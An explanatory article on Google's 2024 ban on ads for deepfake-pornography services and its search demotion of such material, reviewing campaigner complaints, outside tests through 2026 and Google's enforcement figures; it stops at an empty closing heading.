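# Google's 2024 measures against deepfake pornography in advertisements and search results

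## Why Google came under pressure to act

In May 2024 Google banned advertisements for services that make sexually explicit deepfakes. On 31 July 2024 it announced that it would rank such material lower in search results and make it easier for the people shown to have it removed. These measures followed several years of complaints from victims, campaigning organisations and journalists, many of whom had asked Google to do more.

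A sexual deepfake is a synthetic or altered image or video that shows a real person nude or in a sexual act without that person's consent. Early deepfakes were usually face swaps, made with software that puts someone's face on a pornographic performer's body. The practice took off in 2017, when an anonymous Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting face-swapped videos of actresses. *Fake-porn videos are being weaponized to harass and humiliate women* (2019), a Washington Post investigation reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes an early commission in which the customer supplied 491 photographs of a woman's face and volunteers on a forum delivered the video two days later. By March 2024, according to Kristof's New York Times column *The Deepfake Porn of Kids and Celebrities That Gets Millions of Views* (2024), a 60-second video could be made from one good photograph in half an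 hour.

Sexual deepfakes are a form of nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), which covers sexual images, real or synthetic, made or shared without the consent of the person shown. Google built its protections for real images first, and much of the argument about its slowness depends on this fact.

Kristof cites a study in which 98% of deepfake videos online were pornographic and 99% of the people targeted were women or girls. Celebrities attract the most viewers, but many victims have no public profile. In October 2023 boys at a New Jersey high school made fake nudes of Francesca Mani, then 14, and several of her classmates. Hadero (2023), in *A.I. race prompts fears of deepfake porn proliferating*, reported for the Associated Press that Noelle Martin, an Australian first targeted when she was 17, discovered the fakes through a Google search.

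Two kinds of business serve this demand. Hosting sites publish sexual deepfakes and earn money from advertising and subscriptions. Nudify tools are websites or apps that turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude or sexual image, which users keep, pass around a school or use for blackmail. The analytics company Graphika counted 24 million visitors to 34 nudify websites in September 2023 alone, and *‘Nudify’ apps that use AI to undress women in photos are soaring* (Murphy, 2023) publicized the figure widely. The two kinds of business pose different problems for a search engine. A victim can report each page of a hosting site on which she appears, but nudify tools seldom display what their users make, so she finds nothing there to report. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, pointed out that a ranking penalty triggered by removals would therefore leave nudify tools mostly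 unaffected.

### Crawling, indexing and ranking

A search engine uses programs called crawlers to follow links from page to page and copy what they find. It stores the copies in an index. When somebody types a query, ranking software finds the matching pages in the index and sorts them by how relevant and reliable they appear to be.

Google can demote a page or site in its results or remove it from its index. Most users will never scroll far enough to see a demoted page, but a persistent one will, and a page that drops for one query may stay near the top for another. A page removed from the index doesn't appear in any Google search. Neither step changes the page itself, which anyone with the address can still open and other search engines may still list.

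An affected person, or their representative, can file a removal request to have Google stop showing a given result. These requests usually cover individual web addresses, so Google can grant a hundred of them against a hosting site and still list the rest of its pages. Campaigners therefore kept asking Google to de-index whole sites.

### Complaints and investigations, 2021 to 2024

The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American organisation that campaigns against pornography, says it made its own request for de-indexing in 2021. It compared the step to Google's action that year against "slander sites", which publish unverified accusations about private people. In March 2022 it sent Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter with eight requests. NCOSE wanted Google to take down reported material before investigating, require uploaders to prove consent, and stop requiring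 victims to take screenshots of their own abuse. It also proposed that platforms that refused to delete such material should risk a lower ranking, similar to the penalty Google announced in 2024. Other requests went well beyond non-consensual intimate imagery, including one to limit pornographic sites in search results to those that verify age and consent. Google was concerned about lawful pornography and was never likely to accept every request.

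In December 2022, Amnesty International raised problems with Google's process for removing content, on behalf of South Korean women whose abusers had filmed them or spread sexual videos of them. Its *South Korea* (2022) drew on a survey of 25 survivors and activists. All eleven who had complained through Google said they had trouble confirming whether the company had dealt with their requests. One survivor waited just over a year from receipt of her request to the outcome. She had taken hundreds of screenshots and ticked a box acknowledging that she could be punished for a false statement. One form also required photo identification from people who feared having their images circulated. Google gave no official response, but said in a private meeting that it wanted to do better.

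A year later, Amnesty International (2023) acknowledged that Google had revised many of the pages at issue and added a single button linking to one of the legal forms. Survivors told the organisation that this had not made their situation easier. Google replied on 5 December 2023 that it had a longstanding commitment to fighting such abuse, and pointed to its help pages. The eleven complainants are a small group, and their cases mostly concerned real recordings, but the work they described, finding and reporting every web address, was just as heavy for people shown in fakes.

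In 2023, Bloomberg reporters found that Google Search was the largest source of visitors to sites hosting deepfake pornography. They based this on data from Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic. In mid-2023, Google accounted for 44% of 4 million desktop visits to the best-known site, according to The Star's *Google works to reduce non-consensual deepfake porn in search*, a reprint of a later Bloomberg report. The figure covers only one site and excludes phones, and some visitors may have already known the site and searched for it by name. Even so, the finding made it hard to describe Google as a bystander that occasionally listed a bad page.

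Nudify tools became part of the debate in autumn 2023, after schoolboys in Spain used them on pictures of their female classmates. Clare McGlynn, a British law professor, responded with *New: Deepfake Nudes and Why Google Must Act* (2023), which called on Google to act against the tools.

In January 2024 NBC News searched Google and Microsoft's Bing for the names of 36 female celebrities, each combined with a common word for sexual deepfakes. The top results contained such deepfakes, or links to them, for 34 of the 36 names on Google and 35 on Bing, according to a summary by NBC Washington, a station of the same network. More than half of the top results led to a single hosting site or to one of its competitors. The reporters had switched off the search engines' filters for explicit material and asked specifically for deepfakes, so the test shows what the hosting sites' customers would find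 when looking for fakes, rather than what a fan might come across by accident.

In March 2024, WIRED counted more than 13,000 copyright complaints to Google, covering almost 30,000 addresses on a dozen popular hosting sites, according to an NCOSE update that month. Thousands of women had filed them, including video game streamers. The complaints covered an average of just over two addresses each, which gives some idea of how piecemeal the work was, but the figures do not show how many succeeded. American law gives search engines a strong reason to act quickly on copyright notices, since prompt removal protects them from liability, whereas removing NCII was at the time a matter of Google's own policy. NCOSE had already told Pichai in 2022 that Google seemed to handle copyright claims faster and more thoroughly. Such claims suit a streamer who owns the footage that somebody has altered, but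 they do little for a woman whose picture a photographer or former partner took, because the copyright normally belongs to whoever took it.

Kristof's column followed on 23 March. In one search on Google, seven of the top ten video results were explicit videos involving female celebrities. The same terms brought up ten out of ten on Bing and none on Yahoo. A single search proves little about how often each engine returns such videos, but Yahoo has long bought web results from Microsoft. If it did so here, its results differed from Bing's because of filtering rather than a different index. Kristof also observed that Google answers a query about methods of suicide with a helpline, and so already departs from neutral ranking when it thinks the harm is serious enough. Cathy Edwards, a vice president for search at Google, replied in a statement that the company was "actively developing additional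 safeguards".

By mid-May 2024, Google was lowering sexual deepfakes in its search rankings, a company spokesperson told Bloomberg. Bloomberg Law's *Google Moves Deepfake Porn Sites Lower in Its Search Rankings* (2024) described the change as coming "after months of lobbying by victims and advocates". Some advocates called it too little and too late because the sites still appeared in results, according to The Star's *Google moves deepfake porn sites lower in its search rankings* (2024).

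### The proposals that Google turned down

WIRED published its second investigation in July 2024, about three weeks before Google's announcement. According to Williams (2024), in *Big Tech May (Finally) Be Taking Explicit Deepfakes Seriously*, the investigation found that Google had ignored or declined far more measures against sexual deepfakes than it had adopted. The clearest case was StopNCII, a service launched in 2021 that lets victims share hashes of their images with participating companies. A hash is a short code computed from an image that companies can use to recognise copies without receiving the image itself. Several former Google employees told WIRED anonymously that their superiors had repeatedly refused to use the service, although Meta, TikTok and others already did.

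In an August 2024 television interview with Sy, Corkery and Vela, *Nonconsensual sexual images posted online made worse by deepfakes and AI technology*, WIRED reporter Paresh Dave said that survivors, their advocates and Google's own staff had all suggested ways to reduce the burden on victims. He said management rejected these ideas partly for fear of censoring too much and partly for fear of looking like a regulator of the internet. Dave found it "unfathomable" that the company had not pursued some of the more basic ones. Google employees asked him why the police were not doing more to go after the criminals.

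The Star's *Google plans partnership to fight nonconsensual images* (2025) reports that in April 2024 Google gave UK lawmakers its policy and practical reasons for not joining StopNCII, so the claim that it declined to join does not depend on anonymous sources. The account of management's motives relies largely on insiders and one reporter's interpretation, though it agrees fairly well with Google's public statements.

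In 2015 Amit Singhal, then head of Google Search, announced the company's first policy on intimate images. Singhal (2015), in *"Revenge porn" and Search*, wrote that "Search should reflect the whole web" and presented the removals as a narrow exception, like those for bank account numbers. Nine years later Emma Higham, a product manager, raised a more practical version of this concern in a Bloomberg interview reprinted by The Star. She said too blunt an approach could cut off access to information, and mentioned adult performers who do not want their consensual work pushed down in search results. An actress's real nude scene and a fake of her also appear for similar queries, and Higham (2024), in *How we're addressing explicit fake content in Search*, conceded that telling them apart is hard for a search engine.

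These are good reasons not to demote everything explicit, but much weaker reasons to keep indexing a site devoted entirely to sexual deepfakes, which has hardly any consensual work to protect. A defender of Google could answer that somebody must still decide which sites qualify, and that a company handling most of the world's searches should be slow to remove whole sites from its results. That concern is serious in general, but it applies least to the few large hosting sites that the press repeatedly singled out.

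### How late was Google?

Critics sometimes wrote as though Google had done nothing before 2024. The record is longer than that.

| Date | What Google introduced | Did it cover sexual deepfakes? |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | Removal on request of "revenge porn", private sexual images posted without consent | Written with real images in mind |
| September 2018 | Removal on request of fake pornography | Yes |
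| By March 2022 | Detection of copies by hash, and an option to filter explicit results after a request | Google announced the equivalent for fakes in July 2024 |
| August 2023 | Blurring of explicit images by default, a wider removal policy and simpler forms | Blurring covered explicit images of every kind |
| Spring 2024 | Demotion of sexual deepfakes | Yes |

Google introduced its policy on fake pornography in 2018, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, which reported it within months. Victims of deepfakes could therefore apply for removal less than a year after the technique became notorious. By April 2024, Google's help page listed three conditions: the applicant was identifiable, the image was a fake showing them nude or in a sexual situation, and it was distributed without their consent.

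Google's delay in extending existing protections to deepfakes was damaging. In a March 2022 letter, NCOSE thanked Google for using hashes to find copies of nonconsensual images and for adding an "explicit content filtering" box to the form in 2021. Higham wrote in July 2024 that such protections had already worked for other kinds of nonconsensual imagery and that Google had "now built the same capabilities" for fakes. Fakes may have been harder to handle in some respects, but matching copies of them is no harder than matching copies of photographs. For at least two years, Google had a method that spared some victims from reporting each copy, but it did not offer the equivalent to people in deepfakes until the summer of 2024.

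Blurring is only weak evidence against the charge. Romain (2023) introduced it in *New privacy tools to help you stay safe and in control online* as protection against seeing explicit images by accident, and most users could turn it off. It did not change the order of results. Google's measures before 2024 therefore either required the victim to act or hid images from people who had not been looking for them.

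### What moved the company

Higham said Google based the July changes on feedback from "experts and victim-survivors". Bloomberg attributes them to lobbying, which may refer to the same meetings. Both accounts suit their sources, since a company would rather be seen to consult than to give way to bad press, and NCOSE presents Google's policy changes since 2013 as a result of its own advocacy.

WIRED's July investigation cannot have started the ranking changes, because Google confirmed them in mid-May, and search traffic to the two largest hosting sites had been falling since April, according to Bloomberg data quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Lowers Search Rankings Of Deepfake Porn Sites* (2024). The investigation may have affected the timing of Google's later announcement, or the changes to removal that came with it. If Edwards's statement in Kristof's column was accurate, the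 column did not prompt the work either. NBC's test in January and Bloomberg's traffic finding from the year before fit the timeline better, but people outside the company have no evidence beyond the timing that either led to the changes.

The pressure on Google probably built up over time. By 2022, NCOSE and Amnesty had drawn the company's attention to its removal process, and it was already adjusting its forms. Press coverage then embarrassed Google over its ranking of sites that hosted deepfake pornography, just as new software was rapidly increasing the amount of such material. Higham cited that increase as a reason for acting. Outside pressure probably explains why Google acted in 2024 rather than later. Its long-standing reluctance to police the web better explains why it demoted the hosting sites instead of de-indexing them, as campaigners had asked.

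## The May 2024 advertising ban and its enforcement

Google's reasons for caution over search results applied much less to advertising. A search engine meant to reflect the whole web has some reason to list pages its operator objects to, but Google sells advertising space on its own terms and can refuse customers. The first measure it announced in 2024 changed those terms.

### What the rule forbids

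Google posted the rule on 1 May 2024 and began enforcing it on 30 May, which gave advertisers four weeks to withdraw ads that broke it. Google's *Update to Inappropriate Content Policy (May 2024)* (2024) forbids ads that promote the creation or distribution of synthetic content "altered or generated to be sexually explicit or contain nudity". Its examples are sites or apps that claim to generate deepfake pornography, instructions for making it, and endorsements or comparisons of services that offer it. The last example would apply to marketers who make no images themselves but earn commission by ranking these services.

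The rule does not mention consent, and it applies even if the person in the image is invented. It therefore covers more than sexual deepfakes. This makes it easier to apply, because a reviewer looking at an ad cannot know whose photographs customers will upload or whether those people have consented.

Google classes a breach of the ban as "egregious". It suspends the advertiser's account as soon as it detects the ad, without warning, and does not allow the advertiser back.

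A parallel rule took effect the same month for Shopping ads, the product listings with pictures and prices that Google shows beside search results. Google's *Policy update* (2024) bars the promotion of services that "generate, distribute, or store" synthetic sexual content, which plainly covers hosting sites as well as nudify tools. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads To Disallow Services For Deepfake Sexual Content*, the ban also applies to AdMob, which places ads inside mobile apps, and Ad Manager, which publishers use to sell ad space on their pages. In October 2025 Google revised its advertising policy on child sexual abuse imagery. Google's *Update to the Inappropriate Content* (2025) explicitly covers AI-generated material and warns that Google may report offenders to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases.

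### Neutral on Google, explicit elsewhere

Google already barred sexually explicit ads before May 2024, but that rule applied to what the ad showed. The maker of a nudify tool could buy a harmless-looking Google ad for a "face swap" or "photo editor" and describe the same product elsewhere as a tool for making pornography. The new rule closes this gap by covering the service behind the ad.

404 Media, a technology news site, found that a face-swap app in Google's app store, Google Play, was advertising on deepfake pornography websites, where it promoted its ability to make sexual videos of people without their consent. After the site's report, Google suspended the app under its App Promotion policy, which forbids developers to use sexually explicit ads to send people to a Google Play listing. The suspension was thus for how the developer had marketed the app, and the developer continued to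 offer the same function on its own website. Emanuel Maiberg of 404 Media, in a passage about Apple that Indicator's *THIS WEEK IN FAKES* quotes, described a "dual use" problem with face-swapping apps, which look harmless in the store but advertise sexual fakes on platforms the store's owner does not control.

The May 2024 rule only partly solves that problem. Google's first example is a site or app that *claims* to generate deepfake pornography, and a careful developer won't say so anywhere a Google reviewer is likely to look. To catch that developer, Google has to test the software or search for its ads on other companies' platforms, and both take far more work than reading an ad.

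### Ads in search results, August 2024

Alexios Mantzarlis of Indicator tested the ban about two months after enforcement began. Over a week, he typed nine queries about AI undressing into Google Search and received 15 different ads, which led to ten websites or apps. One advertiser appeared to have run hundreds of Google ads, mostly for legitimate uses but including a couple for an undressing tool. Another told visitors that its outfit generator could remove clothes. A third had run at least 15 ads on Google. Its site suggested the names of female celebrities as tags and let users generate pictures with a model made only for pornography.

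Mantzarlis thought the ads had got through because of mistakes by classifiers (software that sorts ads automatically) or human reviewers, and he did not accuse Google of wilful blindness. He expected most of the ads to disappear soon after he published. But he complained that nudify tools were a known problem, and that the fact they could still advertise suggested the teams working on it needed more staff. The first advertiser fits his explanation, since two bad ads among hundreds of ordinary ones are easy to miss. Google's failure to catch the second is harder to excuse, because that advertiser's site made almost exactly the claim that Google had listed as its first example.

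Google told 404 Media that it had reviewed "the ad in question" and permanently suspended the advertiser, and that such services could neither advertise through its platforms nor earn revenue through Google Ads. It also promised to suspend any other such advertisers it found. Futurism noted that the spokesperson did not address why advertisers could pay to appear for such search terms. Google could have refused to sell any ads against a short list of queries, so that it would not have to judge each advertiser separately. That would also have shut out a victims' charity or a law firm wanting to reach the same searchers, but this drawback looks small next to the benefit.

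Fifteen ads in one person's searches show that banned ads still ran, but they are weak evidence of how often the ban failed, because nobody outside Google knows how many similar ads it rejected that week.

### Ads inside Google Play

In April 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a research group run by the American non-profit Campaign for Accountability, published *Dangerous by Design*, a larger test of whether the Apple and Google app stores' own search and advertising systems led people to apps that could digitally undress women. The group had reported in January that the two stores together held more than 100 such apps, and each company had then removed more than two dozen.

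The researchers set up new accounts on an iPhone and an Android phone. They entered seven search terms, ranging from names for undressing tools to broader phrases about face swapping and adult AI, and downloaded the top ten apps for each, including sponsored ones. They tested the apps on AI-generated photographs of women who do not exist and used only free features. If an app had no free features, they looked at the templates it offered. Many apps came up more than once, so the Google Play searches produced 49 different apps, 20 of which could undress or sexualise women. The share was similar in Apple's store, at 18 of 46.

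The project's count of 20 covered apps that could show a woman "nude or scantily clad", and several of those it described refused to remove a woman's top but agreed to put her in a bikini. The project argued that this still broke Google Play's ban on apps that degrade or objectify people. One developer replied that swimwear is not sexual content under any standard definition. Another said that Google had investigated its app after the January report and found it fully compliant. A fake bikini picture of a schoolmate can certainly humiliate her, but describing all 20 apps as makers of nudes would overstate the finding. Three apps that had produced nudity in January produced only bikini pictures by the spring, so the January report seems to have had some effect on what developers allowed.

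Two of the test's seven searches on Google Play brought up a scrolling row of sponsored apps halfway down the top ten results. The row held dozens of apps, many of them openly pornographic. Google had been paid to show one app that offered a template for removing clothes, with instructions to upload a photograph of a real person, and another that turned a picture of a clothed woman into a video of her undressing. The second app was listed in the store as suitable for ages 13 and up.

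Google Play's content policy bars apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing". Google's advertising policy separately covers paid placements, and the Tech Transparency Project quotes that policy's ban on synthetic sexual content, which Google introduced in May 2024. An app that undresses people can therefore break one policy by being in the store and the other by advertising there.

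Google removed seven apps after the project and Bloomberg shared the findings, and Apple removed 15. Dan Jackson, a Google spokesperson, said the company had suspended many of the apps identified, though it had removed only seven, and was still working through the rest. He said Google investigates "when violations of our policies are reported to us". His statement concerned apps, but the advertising rule penalizes the advertiser's account, and he did not say whether Google had closed any accounts.

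The project explained these failures less charitably than Mantzarlis did. It pointed out that the stores earn money both from the ads and from a share of what users pay inside the apps, and suggested that this may have made both companies less vigilant. Michelle Kuppersmith, head of the parent organisation, said in Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* that the two companies "are not passive players". According to the analytics firm AppMagic, the apps had taken more than $122 million across both stores over their lifetimes. Even if Google had kept 30% of the whole sum, including Apple's part, it would have earned about $37 million over several years, which is trivial for a company of its size. Money is therefore a weak explanation for letting the apps in on purpose. It may still help explain neglect, since a company that earns a little from each mistake has little financial reason to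 fix it quickly.

### Disguised apps and ads on other platforms

By autumn 2026, apps that generated sexual deepfakes were using more elaborate disguises to look harmless on Google. An investigation by WIRED and the non-profit AI Forensics found more than 400 connected apps and domains posing as pet-portrait makers, language courses and fitness aids. Patel (2026) reports in *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds* that each app, once installed, sent a remote server the user's language, an identifier and the source that had referred them. The server then decided whether to show the advertised features or a hidden generator of sexual images. A store reviewer would see pet portraits, while someone who had arrived through an explicit ad on Facebook or Instagram might see the generator, though the researchers did not establish every condition that opened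 it. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* that the researchers traced the network to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong.

In September 2026 the researchers found 27 of these apps on Google Play, with more than 350,000 combined downloads. Google had removed most of them before WIRED contacted the company, an improvement on the earlier cases, in which its removals followed a message from a reporter or researcher. But one app had passed 100,000 downloads, and a user had written in a public review that it contained templates for child sexual abuse material.

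The explicit ads for this network ran on Meta's platforms, where Google's advertising rule does not apply. Indicator had found more than 25,000 ads for nudify tools on Meta during 2025, while Mantzarlis saw 15 on Google in one week of 2024. The two counts come from different methods and periods, so they are not directly comparable, but Meta was clearly a major advertising channel for these tools. Even if Google's ban kept all such ads off its own services, Google Play could still supply the apps to customers who found them through ads on Meta.

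### Ads that earn money for hosting sites

The ads described so far all bring customers to a tool. A hosting site, by contrast, earns money when visitors see or click the ads on its pages. The advertiser may be a respectable business that does not know where its ad has appeared. Google sells this service to website owners under separate publisher policies, which also prohibit sexually explicit content and the promotion of synthetic sexual imagery.

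Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale examined this side of the trade in "The Backbone of Abuse", published in the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety* in September 2026. According to Cole (2026) in *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds*, they collected 400 web addresses through keyword searches and Google Alerts, narrowed them to 88 sites hosting AI-generated NCII, and used web-analysis tools to identify the companies serving each site. Most of the rejected addresses had nothing to do with deepfakes, and some belonged to gambling, travel or cooking sites that used the keywords to attract searchers.

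Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) reports that 38 of the paper's 88 sites were devoted to such imagery. The researchers found 34 of those 38 within the first two pages of Google results, though some of their searches used a site's name or full address. Google accounted for 40 of the 92 advertising services they identified across all 88 sites, and for 20 of the 40 on the 38 dedicated sites. It also supplied 31 of the 38 with security certificates, which let a browser make an encrypted connection.

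These counts do not support Cole's statement that Google provided advertising space for the majority of the sites. A site that uses three advertising services counts three times, so 92 is the number of services, not sites. If each of Google's 40 entries belongs to a different site, Google's advertising was present on 45% of the 88 sites. By the same reasoning, it was present on at most 20 of the 38 dedicated sites, or 53%. The method also detects which services a site has installed and does not measure payments, so Google may have stopped serving ads to some of these sites while its code remained on their pages.

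Google told Cole, "Without the specific domains from the report, we can't investigate these claims." It added that it treats monetising non-consensual explicit content as an egregious violation, and blocks ads on the offending site or suspends the account. Asking for the domains is reasonable, since nobody can check an unnamed site. But Google said in the same reply that its search engine demotes sites with a high number of removals against them. It must therefore keep a record of those sites, and could compare that record with its list of advertising publishers without the researchers' help.

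According to Bot Mutiny's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Among Infrastructure Providers Serving Deepfake Abuse Sites* (2026), Morgan told 404 Media that the study's researchers do not accuse providers of knowingly helping the sites. She wants providers to cut off a site once somebody has identified it, and to work with governments and non-profits on a shared, verified list of addresses.

### Google's own enforcement figures

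Only Google could provide the number of ads for nudify tools it has stopped, but its annual ad safety reports do not include that figure. Google's *Ads Safety Report* for 2024 and *2025 Ads Safety Report* give totals for broad categories. Google counts violations of the deepfake rule under "inappropriate content", together with all other violations of that policy.

| What Google blocked or acted against | 2024 | 2025 |
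|---|---|---|
| Ads, all policies | 5.1 billion | 8.3 billion |
| Ads, inappropriate content | 42 million | 147 million |
| Ads, adult or sexual content | 122.5 million | 321 million |
| Publisher pages, sexual content | 1.2 billion | 409 million |

The number of ads blocked for "inappropriate content" more than tripled in a year, but the increase could come from any part of the policy, from better detection, or from more attempts to run such ads. The fall in publisher pages is just as hard to interpret.

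Google also says that, of the 8.3 billion ads it blocked or removed in 2025, it stopped over 99% before anyone saw them. This is consistent with everything the outside tests found. The remainder could be as many as 83 million ads, and the figure excludes any ad that Google never recognised as a violation, which is the kind that Mantzarlis and the Tech Transparency Project looked for.

In the 2024 report, Google said that more than 100 experts worked on its campaign against scam ads that used AI-generated likenesses of celebrities, that it suspended over 700,000 advertiser accounts, and that reports of such ads fell by 90%. It gave no comparable figures for nudify tools in either year.

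## The search ranking changes and their measured effect

Google's totals for blocked ads were too broad to show what happened to nudify tools. For search, the company published a more precise figure, reporting that exposure to certain results fell by over 70%. Outsiders have also collected traffic data and counted links. They did not all measure the same thing, and their findings differ sharply depending on the search terms.

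### How Google lowers sexual deepfakes

Higham's post of 31 July 2024 announced several changes to ranking. Google ranks explicit fakes lower in many searches where they are likely to appear. If the query asks for fakes of a named person, it also tries to put non-explicit content, such as news articles, at the top "when it's available". That condition probably favours famous people, because a film star is the subject of many articles, while a schoolgirl whose classmates have made fakes of her may have no other pages under her name, leaving Google with little to show instead.

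Higham offered no method for telling an actress's real nude scenes from fakes of her, only "ongoing improvements". A good fake looks like a real scene, so a search engine presumably has to rely on clues outside the image, such as the words around it and the kind of site that published it.

The last change uses granted removal requests as evidence that a site has published material that breaks Google's policies. Once a site has many removals for fake explicit imagery, Google ranks the site's other pages lower too, including pages about people who have never complained. One victim's requests can therefore help others, but the penalty starts only after enough victims have found and reported the pages about them, and Google has not said how many removals it takes.

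This rule began as a response to sites that charge people to take down damaging information about them. In December 2023, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Updates Spam And Ranking Systems Guidance*, Google added removals of nonconsensual explicit imagery to the grounds for demotion. The same edit deleted a sentence about "automatic protections" that kept such images from ranking high when a query included a name. Search Engine Journal thought Google had dropped the sentence because it was redundant, which may be right. The deleted sentence shows that Google had claimed to protect searches for names well before it announced a similar protection for fakes.

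In July 2024 Google reworded the guidance again. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains Search Algorithm Updates Around Deepfakes* (2024) prints the old and new versions side by side, and the new one lists "explicit non-consensual fake content" separately. The December wording could already have covered fakes, so the edit may have clarified the rule more than extended it. In both versions, Google says only that it "may" demote such sites, so outsiders have to watch a particular site's ranking to learn whether Google has demoted it.

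### What the 70% figure covers

Higham wrote that the year's updates had "reduced exposure to explicit image results on these types of queries by over 70%", referring to queries that specifically seek sexual deepfakes and include a person's name. The figure does not cover searches for deepfake pornography in general or for tools to make it.

A hypothetical example shows how much this leaves out. Suppose that before the changes, three kinds of search each showed users the material they sought 1,000 times a month, and that Google then improved only the first kind while nudify tools became more popular.

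| Invented search | What searchers saw | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A name plus words asking for fakes | Explicit images | 1,000 | 300 |
| Deepfake pornography in general, no name | Explicit images | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A nudify tool | Links to tools | 1,000 | 1,500 |

Google could truthfully report a 70% fall. But across the first two kinds of search, people would have seen only 35% fewer explicit images, and links to nudify tools would have reached 50% more people.

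Even for named searches, the figure covers only image results, so a text link to a hosting site would presumably not count. It also counts explicit images whether they are real or fake, so Google could improve the number by demoting an actress's real scenes along with the fakes. Higham did not explain how Google had measured exposure or how many searches it had examined.

The claim is still plausible. Named searches matter a great deal to victims because an employer or a new acquaintance is far more likely to search for a woman's name than for a general term for deepfakes. However, the 70% figure applies to people who add words asking for fakes, and an employer or acquaintance would usually type the name alone.

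### Traffic to the largest hosting site

The first outside evidence came in May 2024, before Higham's post. Search Engine Roundtable quotes Similarweb figures that Bloomberg reported for MrDeepFakes, then the most popular site for deepfake pornography. In the first ten days of May, desktop visits to the site from search were 21% below the average of the previous six months. Visits from search to the second most popular site were down 25%.

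These figures cover American visitors from all search engines combined. Google handles perhaps 80% to 90% of queries. If it supplied the same share of the site's search visitors, and visits from other engines held steady, the 21% overall fall would mean a fall of about 23% to 26% in visits from Google. However, part of the drop could be a return to normal, because the six months used for comparison included January 2024, when worldwide news about fake images of Taylor Swift may have sent unusual numbers of people looking for such sites.

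Semrush, a company that sells data on search rankings, estimates a site's visibility on Google from its positions for a large set of queries. This measure is less open to the Taylor Swift problem because a burst of public curiosity does not by itself change a site's rankings. Search Engine Roundtable found that MrDeepFakes' visibility fell 11% between April and May, and by 1 August it put the fall at about 40%. This is a rough reading of one site's chart, but the direction agrees with Similarweb's data, and the larger drop by August suggests that Google kept adjusting its rankings after the first reports.

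MrDeepFakes still got 60% of its traffic from unpaid search results in June 2024, according to Indicator. This is consistent with the other figures, because a site that gets 65 of every 100 visits from search and loses 21% of those still gets about 60% of its remaining visits from search. The site depended heavily on search engines, so it might have lost much more traffic under a harsher measure.

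The site closed in May 2025, so any comparison across that date is hard to interpret. The closure of such a popular site would improve Google's results even if Google did nothing.

### The same query 20 months apart

Digitalt Ansvar, a Danish organisation that campaigns for responsible technology, compared search results from before and after Google's changes. On 1 February 2024, it searched for "deepfake porn" on Google, Microsoft's Bing and DuckDuckGo and examined the first 100 results on each. It repeated the search on 10 October 2025. Digitalt Ansvar's *Mindre synligt, stadig søgbart* ("Less visible, still searchable", 2025) counts the links whose descriptions advertised sexual deepfakes or tools for making them.

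| Search engine | 1 February 2024 | 10 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 26 | 33 |
| Bing | 92 | 0 |
| DuckDuckGo | 65 | 0 |

Google initially showed far fewer such links than its rivals, but its count rose by seven, leaving it with far more than they had. The links appeared much lower in its results than before.

Ranking bad links lower can reduce how often people see them even if the number of links rises, because few people read far down the results. Suppose that of 100 searchers, all look at the first ten results, ten look at the next ten, and one looks past the fiftieth. Five bad links in the first ten results and five in the next ten would be seen 550 times in total. Twenty bad links, all below the fiftieth place, would be seen 20 times, so exposure would fall by 96% even though the number of links doubled. These numbers are invented, and Digitalt Ansvar did not measure what people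 saw, but its graph of positions shows a change of this kind.

The query contains no name, so Google's 70% figure does not cover it. The improvement therefore suggests that the changes also affected searches outside that figure. It may also be partly due to the closure of MrDeepFakes, which must have ranked well in 2024. The closure cannot explain the disappearance of 92 links from Bing, and seven of the ten dedicated sites that Digitalt Ansvar found in 2024 appeared again in 2025.

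One query on one day each year is weak evidence for ranking three companies. DuckDuckGo also takes most of its ordinary web results from Bing, so the two zeros may reflect one decision by Microsoft. Digitalt Ansvar judged each result by its description without opening the page. This spared the researchers from viewing abuse, but they may have counted some dead or misleading links and missed sites with more discreet descriptions.

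The organisation also looked up Similarweb's traffic estimates for these sites. In September 2025, an estimated 43% to 83% of visitors came from search engines, depending on the site. Ranking a site lower for general queries does not stop those who search for it by name.

### Nudify tools in ordinary results

Google's 33 links included nudify tools as well as hosting sites. The ranking penalty for removals has little effect on the tools, because they seldom display the fakes their users make, so victims usually have nothing to report. A tool used to make many fakes could therefore rank as well as a legitimate photo editor. Mantzarlis wrote in Indicator that Google was "not yet ready to go after undressers in Search", and called this a mistake.

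Later tests support what he said. Lai (2025) reported in *A year on* a test by Internet Matters, a British organisation that advises parents on online safety. In November 2025 its researchers entered three terms on Google, Bing and Yahoo. One was based on the usual name for these tools, and the other two described undressing someone with AI in plainer words. They counted unpaid results on the first page, with parental controls on at the broadband connection and the search engines' own filters set to blur or moderate.

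| Search term | Google (10 results) | Bing (10 results) | Yahoo (7 results) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual name for the tools | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First plainer description | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Second plainer description | 9 | 2 | 2 |

Searching for the tools by their usual name returned articles about the problem. Lai took this as a sign of growing awareness, though Google's policy of ranking news above explicit pages would also produce this result. Changing a word or two in the search returned a page made up almost entirely of tools. In all, the researchers found 21 nudify sites, none of which asked visitors to prove their age.

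In the Danish test, Bing showed no links to nudify tools among 100 results for one query. A month later, eight of its first ten results for a different query led to such tools. Microsoft had evidently not removed those sites from Bing's index. It seems to have cleaned up the results only for particular queries, so people could still find the sites by wording their search differently.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and online harm, had also searched for nudify tools using three terms. 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media* reports that Google, Yahoo and Bing each returned at least one tool in the first 20 results for every term. Bing did worst, listing a tool first each time. Because the finding shows only that at least one tool appeared among 20 results, it is less informative about Google than Internet Matters' counts.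 The institute also found that 31 sites offering such tools drew a combined 21 million visits a month, though not all of those visitors came through search.

### Demotion or de-indexing

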